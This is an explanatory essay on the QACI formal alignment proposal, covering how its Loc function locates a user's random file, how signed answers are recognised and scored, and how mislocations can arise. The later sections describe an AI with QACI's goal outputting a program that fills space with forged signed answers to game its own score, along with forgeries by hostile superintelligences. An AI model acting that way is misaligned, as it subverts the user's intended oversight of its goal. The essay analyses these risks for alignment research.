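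The published definition of Loc uses constrained mass, a notation Leake invented, written M[ … ]. Leake dislikes the usual random variables because it is ambiguous where in an expression a sampled value replaces them. M is shorthand for a sum, with variables and conditions listed under it. Some of the variables have a distribution attached. For every combination of values that meets the conditions, the sum includes one term, which is the masses of the values multiplied by the expression in the brackets.

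Leake and Persson give a small example that a reader can check by hand. The variable *x* is 1, 2 or 3, with masses 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The variable *h* is either "the smaller of" or "the larger of", with mass 0.5 each. The condition is that *x* is odd, and the expression is *h*(*x*, 2). Four combinations remain:

| *x* | *h* | Product of the masses | *h*(*x*, 2) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
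| 1 | smaller | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 1 | larger | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 3 | smaller | 0.15 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 3 | larger | 0.15 | 3 | 0.45 |

The result is 0.90. It isn't an average, because the masses of *x* sum to only 0.6, the condition removes 0.2 of that, and the remaining 0.4 isn't rescaled to 1. If the expression in the brackets is 1, the result is 0.4, the total mass of everything that meets the conditions. QACI often uses M[1] to measure how much of the available mass meets a set of requirements.

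### The full weight

Loc takes four inputs. They are the starting state α of a universe, a distribution δ over its world-states that says when to look, the blob *b*, and a string ξ (xi) of background information. For each γ it returns a weight, which in ordinary notation is:

Loc(α, δ, *b*, ξ)(γ) = Σ K⁻(*f*, *g* | ξ) · δ(ω) · (1/2^*n*) · S(ω, *g*(*b*′, τ)) ÷ (*R*g + *R*f)

The sum covers every combination of a program pair (*f*, *g*), a world-state ω and an *n*-bit blob *b*′ for which *f*(ω) = (*b*, τ), the round trip works for all blobs, and *g* with this τ produces the function γ. For each program pair, the sum counts only the matching world-states with the most mass in δ. If several pairs produce the same γ, their weights add up.

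K⁻(*f*, *g* | ξ) is the simplicity of the two programs taken together, given the background information ξ. It is high when the programs need little text beyond what ξ supplies. This factor leaves out the string τ, which holds the rest of the universe, because penalizing τ for its length would make any large world impossible to use. *f* and ω fix τ completely, so it isn't a further guess that needs its own weight.

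δ(ω) is the mass of the world-state at the time in question, which is higher for near futures than for distant ones.

The factor S(ω, *g*(*b*′, τ)), which Leake and Persson call SimilarPasts, measures how much of their past the original and altered states share. For every earlier state, it multiplies that state's mass by the mass of each of the two states in its future, then adds up the results. Two quantum branches that separated a moment ago would score high, and a state that the universe never reaches scores zero. This factor penalizes the programs that keep the file and discard Cindy.

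The factor 1/2^*n* turns the sum over *b*′ into an average over all possible replacements. This is a strange average to take, because QACI only ever inserts readable questions. Files with up to a thousand characters of text followed only by spaces make up about 2^(−7,999,992,000) of all gigabyte files, and nearly all of the rest are noise. A pair of programs might swap one piece of noise for another without disturbing the world, but damage the world whenever it inserts a readable question. That pair would get almost the same average as one that never does damage. It seems better to measure the shared past for the question actually in use.

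*R*g is the number of steps *g* needs to build the altered state, and *R*f is the number *f* needs to take it apart. Dividing by their sum favours programs that read the file directly over those that reach it by a long calculation. K⁻ already penalises the steps needed to print the programs' text, but not the steps needed to run them, which *R* counts.

The penalty for running time is mild compared with the one for length. If a state takes 10^120 symbols to write down, *f* and *g* each need at least about 10^120 steps, which divides the weight by roughly 2^400. Storing the gigabyte inside the programs would divide it by 2^16,000,000,000. But the running-time penalty does favour small worlds, and it favours the pair that discards everything but the file even more. The formula counts the steps *f* takes on the altered state but not those it takes on the original, so a program that builds a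 nearly empty universe incurs almost no running-time penalty, and only the shared-past factor counts against it.

In the six-bit world, suppose that the pair from the table has a simplicity of 0.001, that ω has a mass of 0.04 in δ, and that the shared past averages 0.01 over the eight altered states. Each program takes one step per bit, so the two need 12 steps. With these invented numbers, the weight is:

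0.001 × 0.04 × 0.01 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.000000033

The pair that flips bits has 1/64 of the simplicity. If flipping raises the running time to 18 steps and everything else is equal, the pair gets 1/96 of this weight.

### What the total means

The weights of all the functions γ sum to less than 1, usually much less. K⁻ spreads a total mass of 1 over every pair of programs, and nearly all pairs fail the conditions and contribute nothing. For the pairs that pass, each further factor can only lower the weight. Since each program takes at least one step, dividing by running time is enough to keep the total at or below one half.

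Leake and Persson deliberately don't rescale this total to 1. In their account, it measures how much of the blob Loc finds at all, so a hypothesis about the universe gets more weight when the file is easier to find in it. If the total is 10^(−6) in one universe and 10^(−9) in another, the first gets a thousand times the influence of the second before other factors are counted. If both totals were rescaled to 1, a universe where the file exists only under an absurdly contrived reading would count as much as ours.

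In the dialogue, Leake also describes the total as, in a sense, the probability that the blob is somewhere in the world-state. That description fits the first version of Loc better than the final one, which divides by the running time of *f*. A universe in which *f* takes twice as long to run is not half as likely to contain the file. Leake more loosely calls the separate factors "confidence amounts", numbers between 0 and 1 for how well a combination captures the intended thing. Multiplying them works like a graded "and". This description indicates whether each factor should raise or lower the result, but not by how much. Dividing by the square of the running time, or by its square root, would fit it equally well. The choice hardly affects how our world compares with one that has no file in it, but it could affect how two readings of the same world compare when they differ mainly in running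 time.

### Charging for shared knowledge only once

An earlier version of the formula multiplied K⁻(*f*) by K⁻(*g*). The final version draws the two programs as a pair, because both must contain a description of how the world stores the file, and K⁻ counts information repeated within a pair only once. If that description takes 1,000 bits and each program needs another 50 bits of its own, the programs take 2,100 bits when drawn separately and 1,100 as a pair. Drawing them as a pair therefore raises their weight by a factor of 4^1,000.

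The difference matters because some hypotheses need only a short description. If a universe's tape has the file written on it, a few bits are enough to read the file and a few more to replace it. In our world, the file is a pattern of electric charge in a manufactured object on one planet, so specifying how to read it takes many bits. Counting those bits again for the replacement would unjustifiably increase our world's disadvantage.

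The same problem comes up between different uses of Loc. The whole formula locates four blobs: the two observation blobs, the question and the answer. If all four are on one laptop, each search needs the same description of how that laptop's memory works. Leake and Persson therefore let all four searches share the string ξ, the location prior. In their example, ξ might describe how to extract the contents of a specific laptop's memory from physics, so each use of Loc has to specify only a date and a range of memory.

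This is where the formula uses the variant of K⁻ that takes prior information into account:

K⁻(*f*, *g* | ξ) = K⁻(ξ, (*f*, *g*)) ÷ Σ over all pairs (*f*₂, *g*₂) of K⁻(ξ, (*f*₂, *g*₂))

A pair that reuses information in ξ adds little to the combined description, so it keeps a high weight. The final score sums over all possible ξ, weighting each by its simplicity, so the laptop's description is counted only once. If the laptop takes 5,000 bits to describe and each date and address together take 100, four separate searches need 4 × 5,100 = 20,400 bits. With a shared ξ, they need 5,000 + 4 × 100 = 5,400.

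Leake's second purpose was to make the formula find the answer in a similar way to the question. Once ξ describes Cindy's laptop, reading the answer from the same memory takes another 100 bits or so, while reading it from some other pattern in the world requires a whole new description. Programs that reuse ξ therefore get more weight, but a program can still ignore it. Reusing ξ also does nothing to rule out a false answer on the same kind of hardware, since the same description would read that answer with equally few extra bits.

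One character in the dialogue suggests going further and letting ξ use information from the observation blobs, which are full of facts about our world. Leake rejects this because the programs could then return the observations as constants instead of finding them. In the final formula, a program that literally returned a constant would fail the round trip, but the bit-flipping trick would have the same effect. The only penalty for that trick is for the complexity of the flipping pattern, and it would be almost zero if the program could use the observation blob without penalty. Loc could then "find" the blob in any universe with enough room for it. Under the actual rule, ξ may still contain an entire blob, but it is penalized for every bit.

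### The earlier carvers

Loc grew out of what Leake called a carver in *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*. The carver took a world and a piece of data in it, and returned a set of triples. Each triple consisted of a function that extracts data from any other world in the same way, a record of everything else in the original world, and a function that puts a different piece of data back alongside that record. These three parts became *f*, τ and *g*.

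The carver worked on a whole world, which the sketch represented as a program that takes no input and runs forever. Loc works on a world-state, which is the world at one moment. This makes a replacement much easier to interpret, because after changing a file in a single state, we can use the laws of that universe to compute everything that comes after. If we changed the file in an entire history instead, it would be unclear how the rest of the history should adjust.

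The two versions also differ in how they reach the answer. The sketch found one carving for the real question and another for the real answer. It used the first to insert a new question, then applied the second carving's extractor to the altered world. Leake expected that extractor to return garbage in most other worlds, but hoped it would work often enough for the signal to outweigh the noise. The extractor would read the wrong bits if, for example, Cindy took an hour longer over a real question than over gibberish, or if her laptop saved the reply at a different address. QACI now runs Loc again in the future of the altered state and looks for a reply with a recognisable signature, so the place and time of the reply can vary.

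The sketch measured the simplicity of all four functions together, two for the question and two for the answer, to favour carvings that resembled each other. The location prior ξ also favours similar carvings, in a form that extends to any number of searches, which QACI needs once the user makes further calls. Leake also recognised that a carving could not be expected to work for data of unlimited size, and Loc fixes the data's length in advance.

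The sketch preferred simple carvings but had no rule about time. Leake listed this among its dangers because the carver could pick out people answering questions anywhere in the world, including the far future, where another intelligence might have planted them. The suggested remedy was to favour users who come causally before the AI. Loc allows such a rule because it takes the distribution δ as an input, so the stretch of the universe's history to cover can be set for each search. The penalties for running time and for a dissimilar past are also new.

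Leake also listed the danger that accidental details of how Turing machines encode programs could dominate the result. Loc has the same problem, because the choice of machine still sets the relative weight of every pair of programs. It also still relies on the hope that the intended locations will together outweigh all the others. Neither version comes with a proof of this, and the dialogue's closing list of open problems still includes finding better ways to make the locations match the intended world-states.

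## How is the answer recognised and turned into a score for the AI's actions?

Once Loc has found Cindy's random file, it supplies a function γq that can replace it. γq(q′) is then the world-state in which her text editor is about to show the question q′. The formula lets this world run on and searches it for her reply. It uses Loc again for this, but Loc can only search for an exact string, and nobody knows in advance what Cindy will write. Leake and Persson therefore have the formula try every possible answer and record how easy each one is to find:

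QACI(α, γq, ξ, q′)(π) = total weight of Loc(α, futures of γq(q′), Sign(π, q′), ξ)

Here π (pi) is the payload, the text of a possible answer, and Sign adds a mark that shows it is an answer. A call returns a list of texts, each with a mass.

### Signing the answer

Without the mark, the easiest strings to find would win. Any blank disk contains a long run of zeros, so "all zeros" would beat anything Cindy might write. Leake deals with this by attaching to each answer a long string that would not turn up unless somebody had deliberately produced it:

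Sign(π, *k*) = ExpensiveHash(π‖*k*)‖π

The symbol ‖ joins two strings. A hash function turns an input of any length into a random-looking string of fixed length, which changes completely if one character of the input changes. The extra input *k* is the question q′. Cindy writes her text, runs the hash on the text followed by the question, and saves the hash and the text as one file. Questions have no signature because the formula inserts them and so doesn't have to find them.

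A reader of the formalisation wrote that they saw no purpose for cryptographic signing. The name may add to the confusion, because an ordinary digital signature uses a secret key to prove who wrote something, while Sign has no key and anyone with the right machine can sign anything. Its signature shows only that somebody did a large amount of computation on this text and this question.

Leake and Persson set the signature's length at 2^31 bits, or about 268 megabytes. Common hash functions produce 256 bits, which is enough for detecting altered files but too few for a search through whole universes. If a world-state had 10^120 random bits, a given 256-bit string would occur in it by chance about 10^43 times, while a given string of 2^31 bits would almost certainly not occur.

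The signed answer must be as long as the question. For a one-gigabyte question (8,000,000,000 bits), the signature leaves 5,852,516,352 bits, or about 732 megabytes, for the text. The gigabyte comes from the post that tells the story of Cindy, and the signature length comes from a separate post that gives the formalisation.

The hash includes the question because a signature on the text alone would not show what the text was answering. If Cindy had tested the signing software the day before q′ appeared and left the test file on her disk, the formula would count that file as her answer. With q′ in the hash, a file counts only if somebody signed it as a reply to q′.

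The signature is even more important in the quantum sketch of physics, where the "future" of a state includes every later state of the universe, even in branches where the file never changed. Only the signature distinguishes a Cindy who read q′ from the Cindys who saw gibberish.

But the opening question is fixed in advance, and anyone who knows it can sign a reply to it. If Cindy rehearses with the real one, she leaves a valid answer on her disk. Leake's dialogue proposes hashing the text together with some information closely tied to our world, which could help. If the hash included a record of the world made just before the random file was created, answers from earlier rehearsals would no longer be valid.

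### A hash that people can compute and programs can't

Leake and Persson require ExpensiveHash to be something people can compute but that needs more computation than the AI can do, even if the AI finds extremely clever shortcuts. Computing it must also take longer than the correct locating programs, *f* and *g*, could run. Finally, it should resist collisions, where two inputs produce the same hash.

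The condition on *f* and *g* is necessary because a short program can compute a hash, even though the hash looks random. A program that contained a truly random string of 2^31 bits would have its weight divided by 4^(2^31). A program that computes a hash of the same length needs only the text of the hash function, which might take 5,000 bits. Such a program could read Cindy's unfinished draft on the second day, compute the signature and output a signed answer that never existed on her laptop. It could do the same with a shopping list. To pass the round trip, the programs would also need a blank stretch of memory to record any difference between the computed signature and an inserted one.

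Replacing the hash with a fixed random tag would make this worse. No short program could compute the tag, but Cindy would need a copy of it on the laptop. A program could read that copy and attach it to any text without calculating anything.

The protection therefore depends heavily on running time, which Loc penalises only mildly. Doubling the number of steps halves the weight, the same penalty as adding half a bit of program text. Honest programs already need about 2^400 steps to handle a world-state of 10^120 symbols. By the usual estimate, an ordinary computer needs about 2^112 steps to factor a 2,048-bit number, more than all the computers on Earth could carry out in a week. Adding 2^112 steps to 2^400 makes no noticeable difference, so no hash that Cindy could compute on ordinary hardware would meet the condition.

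Leake and Persson suggest using a hash that requires a quantum computer and restricting the AI to classical hardware. This could also work against *f* and *g* if the formula counts their steps on a classical computer. Directly simulating 1,000 quantum bits takes roughly 2^1000 steps, so a program that computed such a hash would lose a factor of about 2^600 compared with an honest one. That is equivalent to 300 extra bits of program text, a useful but not overwhelming penalty. Larger quantum calculations would increase it. The hash would have to give the same output every time and have no classical shortcut, and nobody knows how to prove that no shortcut exists.

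The restriction on the AI is harder to maintain. The AI's single output may launch a successor, which could use any machine that people can use, and other developers' AIs would not be restricted. The first AI can still do its job under the restriction, since it can estimate what Cindy would write without computing the signature.

Leake and Persson hope to eventually state formally that neither the locating programs nor the AI may compute the hash. Leake's alternative to the hash is to require that *f* and *g* be goal-directed agents, but this still needs a definition of an agent.

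### Taking the earliest match

Cindy's signed answer stays on the disk after she saves it, so every later world-state contains it too. Years later, an AI might also fill everything within its reach with signed answers of its own. Loc therefore has an earliest-match rule. For each pair of programs, it keeps only the matching world-states with the most mass in the distribution δ. Because δ gives more mass to nearer futures, these are normally the earliest matches. For example, if Cindy saves her answer in hour 150, a program that reads that part of her disk also finds it in hours 151, 152 and so on, but only the match in hour 150 counts.

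The published notation doesn't quite achieve this. It compares a state only with others that have the same remainder τ. But τ includes everything except the blob, even the position of every clock hand, so practically every state has a unique τ and is compared only with itself.

Leake also deleted the separate condition *f*(ω) = (*b*, τ), thinking the rule made it redundant. The rule gives every state without the blob a value of zero and keeps the states with the highest value. If no reachable state contains the blob, they all tie at zero and the rule keeps them all. Both mistakes are easy to fix. Loc should collect the states where *f* finds *b* with any remainder, keep those with the most mass, and take τ from them.

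Even after this repair, the rule applies to each pair of programs separately, so a different pair might find a forged answer elsewhere, a thousand years later. Only the time weighting would reduce that answer's weight. A thousand years is about 52,000 weeks, so the forgery would have roughly 1/52,000² (one part in 2.7 billion) of the mass of an answer that arrived after one week. A location that took 16 fewer bits to describe would make up for this.

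An earlier post, *QACI*, proposed a stricter formula that would locate the question, the answer and the AI, and accept only cases where they came in that order. The published formula gives less weight to late answers but does not require the answer to come between the question and the AI.

### From a text to a scoring function

The first call uses the fixed opening question, q′₀, which asks for a good scoring of actions. The formula then uses EvalMath to turn the text of the reply into a mathematical object. EvalMath reads the text as an expression in some formal language and returns a set containing the expression's value, or an empty set if the text has no value of the required kind. For example, if the value must be a natural number, "1+2" gives {3} and "hello" gives the empty set.

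Cindy's text has to define a function *F* that takes six inputs and returns an action-scoring function *u* for the finite set of strings that the AI could output. QACI₀ collects the results:

QACI₀(α, γq, ξ)(*u*) = Σ QACI(α, γq, ξ, q′₀)(π), over all texts π that define an *F* with *F*(q, μ1, μ2, α, γq, ξ) = *u*

For example, suppose the search finds four texts. Two are worded differently but define the same scoring function *u*₁, and their masses are 4 × 10^(−12) and 2 × 10^(−12). A third defines *u*₂ and has a mass of 2 × 10^(−12). The fourth is garbled, with a mass of 5 × 10^(−12). QACI₀ gives 6 × 10^(−12) to *u*₁ and 2 × 10^(−12) to *u*₂, and drops the garbled text. This is why a call returns the whole list of texts instead of only the one with the most mass, which here is the garbled one.

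Cindy can't know which universe (α) she is in or how the formula located her question file (γq). Her function receives both as inputs so that she can make further calls. She could instead write out the whole search, but then every call would have to find the question file again. If each search put 1% of its weight in the wrong place, only about 37% of the weight would still be right after a hundred calls. With γq as an input, every call starts from the same file. Each call must still find its own answer, so errors in that search can add up.

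Leake and Persson do not specify the formal language, and choosing one is hard because later answers will contain calls to QACI and EvalMath, so the language must be able to refer to its own evaluation. Without restrictions, this leads to a version of the liar paradox. Consider a text that means "the number 1 if EvalMath finds no value for this text, and nonsense otherwise". If it has no value, its value is 1, and if it has a value, it is nonsense and has none. Logicians know several ways to avoid this, such as dividing the language into levels or giving a value only to expressions whose evaluation eventually ends. The formula needs one that still lets Cindy make long chains of calls.

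### The observation blobs

The calculation so far assumes that we have found the right universe and the right file. The random file helps to find both, as do two observation blobs, μ1 and μ2. Leake and Persson would fill these blobs with a full explanation of the plan, the AI's code, a copy of Wikipedia and other large parts of the internet, and perhaps a language model. The team would make μ1 before generating the random file, and μ2 afterwards but before launching the AI. μ2 would mostly be μ1 with newer material added.

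The one-shot AI has only this fixed set of observations, whereas an ordinary agent keeps receiving new ones. Leake also considers observations that work like a map of the internet, with each page loaded only when the AI looks it up. This would give the AI access to far more information than anyone could download in advance, but the security risks probably rule it out.

The formula first looks for μ1 anywhere in the universe. It then looks for μ2 and for q, each in the future of the state that contains μ1. An ordering condition ensures that q comes before μ2:

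mass of μ2's state in the future of q's state > mass of q's state in the future of μ2's state

If a machine that never branches or repeats a state reaches q at step 100 and μ2 at step 160, the left side is positive and the right side is zero, so the condition holds. If the steps are swapped, it fails. Leake calls this "a bit hacky". Loc finds the first match after a given starting point, so it can't directly search between two points. In a branching universe, the condition compares the dates of q and μ2 but doesn't show that μ2 descends from q, so μ2 could come from a branch where the webcam produced a different random file.

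All of this happens in the unaltered world. The formula doesn't look for μ2 after making the replacement, because μ2 comes later than the file and the team's record might well be different if Cindy had seen a question on her screen.

The location prior ξ is not given the observations as input, because a program that had them could copy a blob instead of finding it. Cindy's function *F* can safely receive them because the formula locates the blobs before it evaluates *F*.

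### The final score

Score combines all of these parts. For each scoring function *u*, the formula calculates a total weight:

*W*(*u*) = Σ Ωα(α) · K⁻(ξ) · *L*(μ1) · *L*(μ2) · *L*(q) · *N*(*u*)

The sum covers every starting state α, every location prior ξ and every set of locations for the three blobs that meets the ordering condition. Each *L* is the weight Loc gives to the corresponding blob's location. *N*(*u*) is the mass of *u* in QACI₀, rescaled so that the masses of all scoring functions for that location sum to 1. In the example with four texts, *u*₁ gets 0.75 and *u*₂ gets 0.25.

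In the simplest version, the score of an action *a* is then a weighted sum:

Score(*a*) = Σ over *u* of *W*(*u*) · *u*(*a*)

The AI receives this expression and looks for an action with a high score. The weights sum to far less than 1, so every score is tiny, but this doesn't affect which action scores highest.

The rescaling in *N* applies only to answers. The totals for the question and the observation blobs are not rescaled, because they help to pick out our world. The total for an answer mostly measures how quickly and conveniently somebody replied, which is no evidence about whether the formula has picked out the right world. Once the formula has located the observations and the question, Leake and Persson want the answer, however hard it is to find.

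Rescaling can change which world has more weight. Suppose the three blobs in our world have a combined weight of 10^(−40), and Cindy's answers have a total mass of 10^(−15). In a spurious world, the blobs have a combined weight of only 10^(−46), but a short answer appears at once and has a mass of 10^(−5). Without rescaling, the spurious world's total is 10^(−51) and ours is 10^(−55), so the spurious world outweighs ours by a factor of ten thousand. With rescaling, our world outweighs the spurious one by a factor of a million.

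Rescaling also has a problem that Leake and Persson don't discuss. Loc gives every text some tiny mass, because a sufficiently contrived program can find any text. If Cindy falls ill and never replies, only such accidental or forged texts remain, and rescaling raises their combined mass to 1. Our world would then keep its full influence on the score, but these texts would determine how it affected the score. A minimum mass for valid answers would prevent this, though someone would have to choose the threshold.

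Rescaling also doesn't remove the advantage of quick replies within a single world. In a branching universe, Cindy answers after an hour in some branches and after six days in others. Six days is 144 hours, so the quadratic time weighting gives the one-hour answer about 20,000 (144²) times as much mass, all else being equal. Branching increases this advantage, because individual later states tend to have smaller shares. Keeping the signing machine locked until the last day of the interval would largely solve the problem.

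### Scoring actions instead of worlds

QACI originally aimed at a utility function over worlds. *one-shot AI, delegating embedded agency and decision theory* shows how such a function would score an AI's output. For each possible world with a gap where the output belongs, the formula inserts the output, runs the world and scores the result. It then adds up the scores, weighting each world by its simplicity. To insert the output in the right place, the formula must locate the AI as well as the user.

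An action-scoring function avoids this step, and Cindy loses nothing. Her function receives the universe, the location of her file and the observation blobs, which may include the AI's code. She can write it to find the AI, insert each possible action, work out what follows and score the resulting world. This moves the work from the designers of the formula to Cindy, who has many more intervals in which to do it.

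In *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, each question covered only one action, so a user might not know whether that action deserved 0.3 or 0.7. The sketch therefore considered asking which of two actions was better, then asking again with the order reversed, and counting a preference only if it stayed the same. With the present formula, Cindy replies once with a function that covers every action, so she can compare them all herself.

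The sketch also cut off very high and very low scores, so that a wrongly located user could not dominate the total by returning an enormous number. The present formula limits scores to the range from 0 to 1, but a function with a minority of the weight can still decide the result if it scores the actions much further apart than the others do. Suppose that Cindy's function has 80% of the weight and gives 0.6 to action A and 0.5 to action B, while a mistaken function with 20% of the weight gives 0 to A and 1 to B. A then scores 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and B scores 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.60, so B wins although Cindy preferred A.

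Cindy can reduce this risk by using the full range of scores. Leake suggests other remedies, such as giving each scoring function a fixed number of votes to distribute or treating extreme scores as less probable. Leake and Persson also consider replacing the weighted sum with Rose bargaining, a method meant to make threats between scoring functions less effective.

A reply under *orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change* gives another reason for the change, in response to a reader who wanted a plan that could start with a weak AI and increase its abilities gradually. According to the reply, if actions are scored, a weaker system could output something modest, such as a textbook or plain advice on ending the immediate danger, while a stronger one could give instructions for building a better AI. This is plausible, but the formula doesn't favour modest actions. The AI would choose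 to output the textbook only if it expected Cindy's function to rank that action above every other action it could think of, and even a weak AI would need a fairly good idea of what that function is.

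## Is the random file unique enough?

Every part of the score depends on Loc giving most of its weight to the file on Cindy's laptop. If something else matches the file and gets more weight, the formula inserts the question there, and whatever happens there next determines the AI's goal. A false match could be a coincidence, other data that a program makes look like the file, an ordinary copy, or a deliberate fake. A gigabyte of random data protects very well against the first two, but does little against deliberate fakes.

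### Coincidence

Suppose that a complete description of the observable universe at one moment takes 10^120 bits. A string could then start at about 10^120 positions. If we divide the age of the universe, 4 × 10^17 seconds, into steps of 5 × 10^(−44) seconds (roughly the shortest interval that means anything in current physics), there have been about 10^61 moments. That makes 10^181 combinations of place and time. A random string of *n* bits has one chance in 2^*n* of matching at each of them, so the expected number of accidental matches is:

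10^181 ÷ 2^*n*

A given string of 601 bits would turn up about once by chance. For 1,000 bits, the expected number is 10^(−120), and for Cindy's eight billion bits, 2^*n* has 2.4 billion digits. Leake chose strings of bits partly because they allow "information-theoretic guarantees", and the guarantee against coincidence is very strong. But 1,000 bits (125 bytes) would have been enough for this, so avoiding coincidence can't be the reason for using a gigabyte.

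### Reading other data through a mask

The count above assumes that a program reads the bits as they are, but Loc accepts any program that passes the round trip. The bit-flipping trick from the six-bit world works at any size. The pattern of flips, or mask, has a 1 wherever the region and the blob differ, so it is their exclusive-or (XOR).

A mask therefore exists for every *n*-bit region in every universe. If the file is random, so is the mask, and no program much shorter than *n* bits can print it. Leake and Persson's simplicity weighting quarters a program's weight for each extra bit, so including the mask multiplies the weight by about 4^(−*n*). An honest program needs an address instead of a mask. The address includes everything required to get from the laws of physics to the right memory cells. If it takes *A* bits, the honest program outweighs the masked one by a factor of about 4^(*n*−*A*).

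The following table uses invented figures. The honest address takes ten million bits, as in the earlier example, and the masked program needs 50 bits to specify a very simple region, such as the first cells of the tape.

| Length of the file | Masked program | Honest program | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 1,050 bits | 10,000,000 bits | mask wins by 4^9,998,950 |
| 10,000,000 bits | 10,000,050 bits | 10,000,000 bits | honest program wins by 4^50 |
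| 8,000,000,000 bits | 8,000,000,050 bits | 10,000,000 bits | honest program wins by 4^7,990,000,050 |

The real reason to make the file long is that it has to be far longer than its own address. Nobody knows exactly how long the address is, so it makes sense to leave a very wide margin.

The number of regions hardly matters, because each of the 2^*c* regions with *c*-bit addresses has a weight of 4^(−*c*), so the weights sum to only 2 over all *c*. Something cleverer than XOR wouldn't help much either. Fewer than 2^(*n*−*k*) programs are shorter than *n* − *k* bits, and each reads one string from a given world-state. The chance that any of them reads a random file from an unrelated world-state is therefore less than 2^(−*k*). With *k* = 1,000, the chance is below 2^(−790) even across all 10^61 moments.

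The argument requires the file to be random in the strict sense, but computers commonly produce "random" data by stretching a short seed, perhaps 256 bits, into a stream as long as the user wants. If Cindy's file were made this way, a program a few thousand bits long could print the entire gigabyte, and could find it in any blank region by using the file as its own mask. The protection would shrink from eight billion bits to a few thousand, which may well be less than the length of the address. Raw webcam noise avoids this problem, but neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so some of it can be compressed, and only the rest counts towards *n*.

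Quantum branching reduces the margin further. If the noise comes from quantum events, Cindy's laptop holds this file in only 2^(−*n*) of the branches, and the honest location is penalized by that factor too. A mask avoids this penalty because it works on any state, including those from before the branching. The honest program's advantage is then a factor of 2^(*n*−2*A*), so the address has to be shorter than half the file. With a one-gigabyte file and a ten-million-bit address, the margin is still enormous.

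### Honest copies

The copies in the laptop's memory and on its disk are in the right room at the right time, so they do no harm when the formula searches for our world and adds their weights together. They cause a problem only when the formula replaces one copy and leaves the others unchanged. The screen doesn't hold a full copy, since at 5,000 characters per screen the file would fill 200,000 screens.

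Copies elsewhere are worse, because a question inserted into them never reaches Cindy. If a backup service uploads the file, some of the weight goes to a server in a data centre. The AI's computer also holds a copy, because the file and both observation blobs are constants in the goal it receives. The formula should exclude this copy by requiring the file to come before μ2, the later observation blob. But if the launch software loads μ1, then the file, then μ2, a program that reads the AI's memory finds all three in the permitted order. Inserting the question there changes the AI's instructions, while Cindy still sees the original random data. Loading the file last would prevent the simplest case of this, and keeping the laptop offline would prevent the backup.

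### Naive and adversarial mislocations

Leake divides mislocations into naive ones, which nobody intended, and adversarial ones, which some agent arranged. The naive kind includes "boltzmann blobs", presumably named after Boltzmann brains, hypothetical minds that form when matter fluctuates by chance. Leake hopes these are not a big problem because the score averages over all locations, so the signal from correct ones should outweigh the noise from the rest.

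For matches in unrelated places, the counting argument supports this hope. It doesn't cover programs that read the right file but damage the world when they replace it, because these may be only slightly longer than the correct ones. The noise may also not be neutral. Because of the rescaling, a location where nobody replies still contributes its full weight through accidental texts, which would tend to be the simplest ones that define a valid scoring function. If one of these gives a high score to every action that begins with a 1, all the naive mislocations will favor those actions, and averaging won't remove the shared bias.

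Adversarial mislocations need much less weight to do damage, because their makers can choose the scores. Suppose that Cindy's function has 90% of the weight, noise has 7% and a forger has 3%:

| Action | Cindy's function | Noise | Forger's function | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.935 |
| B | 0.98 | 0.50 | 1 | **0.947** |
| C | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.065 |

The forger changes the AI's choice from A to B. Because Cindy uses the full range of scores, the forger cannot get C, which she considers a disaster. But it can get any action that she rates within 0.03/0.90, or about 0.033, of her favourite. The AI can choose among an immense number of outputs, so some of them will probably give the forger what it wants and still score almost as high with Cindy as her favourite. Whether this is tolerable depends on what a loss of 0.02 means on her scale. When the forger has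 3% of the weight, the loss might be a small part of the future. If the forger had 30% of the weight and Cindy the remaining 70%, it could get any action within 0.43 of her favourite.

### Forgeries made later

A forger puts copies of the blobs where a short program can read them and attaches a machine that watches the copy of the file. When the formula replaces that copy with a question, the machine responds with a signed text of the forger's choice. The signature doesn't prevent this, since anyone with suitable hardware can sign. Leake expects forgeries mainly from unfriendly alien superintelligences and from AIs built on Earth, including some that QACI might produce.

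An AI with QACI's goal has a motive to do this. The formula searches the whole history of the universe, including everything that follows from the AI's output. So although the AI can't affect Cindy's interval, which is over, it could output a program that fills the surrounding galaxies with fake answers, all of which give that program the highest score. The goal still has a single mathematical value, but that value depends partly on what the AI does.

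The main defence is the weighting by time, and for μ1 it is very weak. The search for μ1 starts at the beginning of the universe, about 13.8 billion years ago. If the machine takes the same number of steps each year, a fake that appears a billion years from now gets (13.8/14.8)² = 87% of the weight of the original. Even a delay of 100 billion years divides the weight by only 68, which a forger can offset with an address about three bits shorter. Saving three bits should be trivial, because old blobs on a manufactured laptop are hard to describe, while a forger can pick whatever location is easiest.

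For the file and μ2, the time weighting may help the forger, because it measures time from μ1. If Cindy generates her file an hour after μ1 and a forger's machine writes its copy a microsecond after its own μ1, the forger gains a factor of (3.6 × 10^9)², equivalent to 32 bits of program text. The forger gains more on μ2, which the honest team makes even later. The earliest-match rule doesn't prevent this, since it compares only the matches of one pair of programs.

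A strict cut-off would work better than a gradual penalty. The stricter early formula accepted only intervals that came before the AI, so the AI's fakes would have no effect, however many it made. This looks like the right remedy for the AI's own forgeries. It wouldn't stop forgeries by an alien civilisation older than ours, and the formula would have to locate the AI using another blob, which a forger could also copy. Leake and Persson mention schemes that tie the locations to the AI's code or its chosen action, but they are not sure that these help much with the failures that worry them.

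### Branches that contain every file

A later AI on Earth can copy the blobs from a disk. In a quantum universe, a distant civilisation that has never heard of Cindy can also produce them, without knowing what they are. It can generate a random gigabyte, write it somewhere simple, and attach a machine that responds if the gigabyte ever turns into a readable question. If every possible outcome occurs in some branch, Cindy's exact file appears in a fraction 2^(−*n*) of that civilisation's branches.

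That fraction is small, but Cindy's own laptop holds the file in the same fraction of our branches, 2^(−*n*), so the factor cancels when we compare the two locations. A longer file would make both less likely to the same degree. That leaves a comparison between a location designed to be easy to find and a laptop that wasn't. Leake leaves open whether many-worlds lets hostile intelligences forge the blobs. Under the published weighting, the answer appears to be yes for the random file alone.

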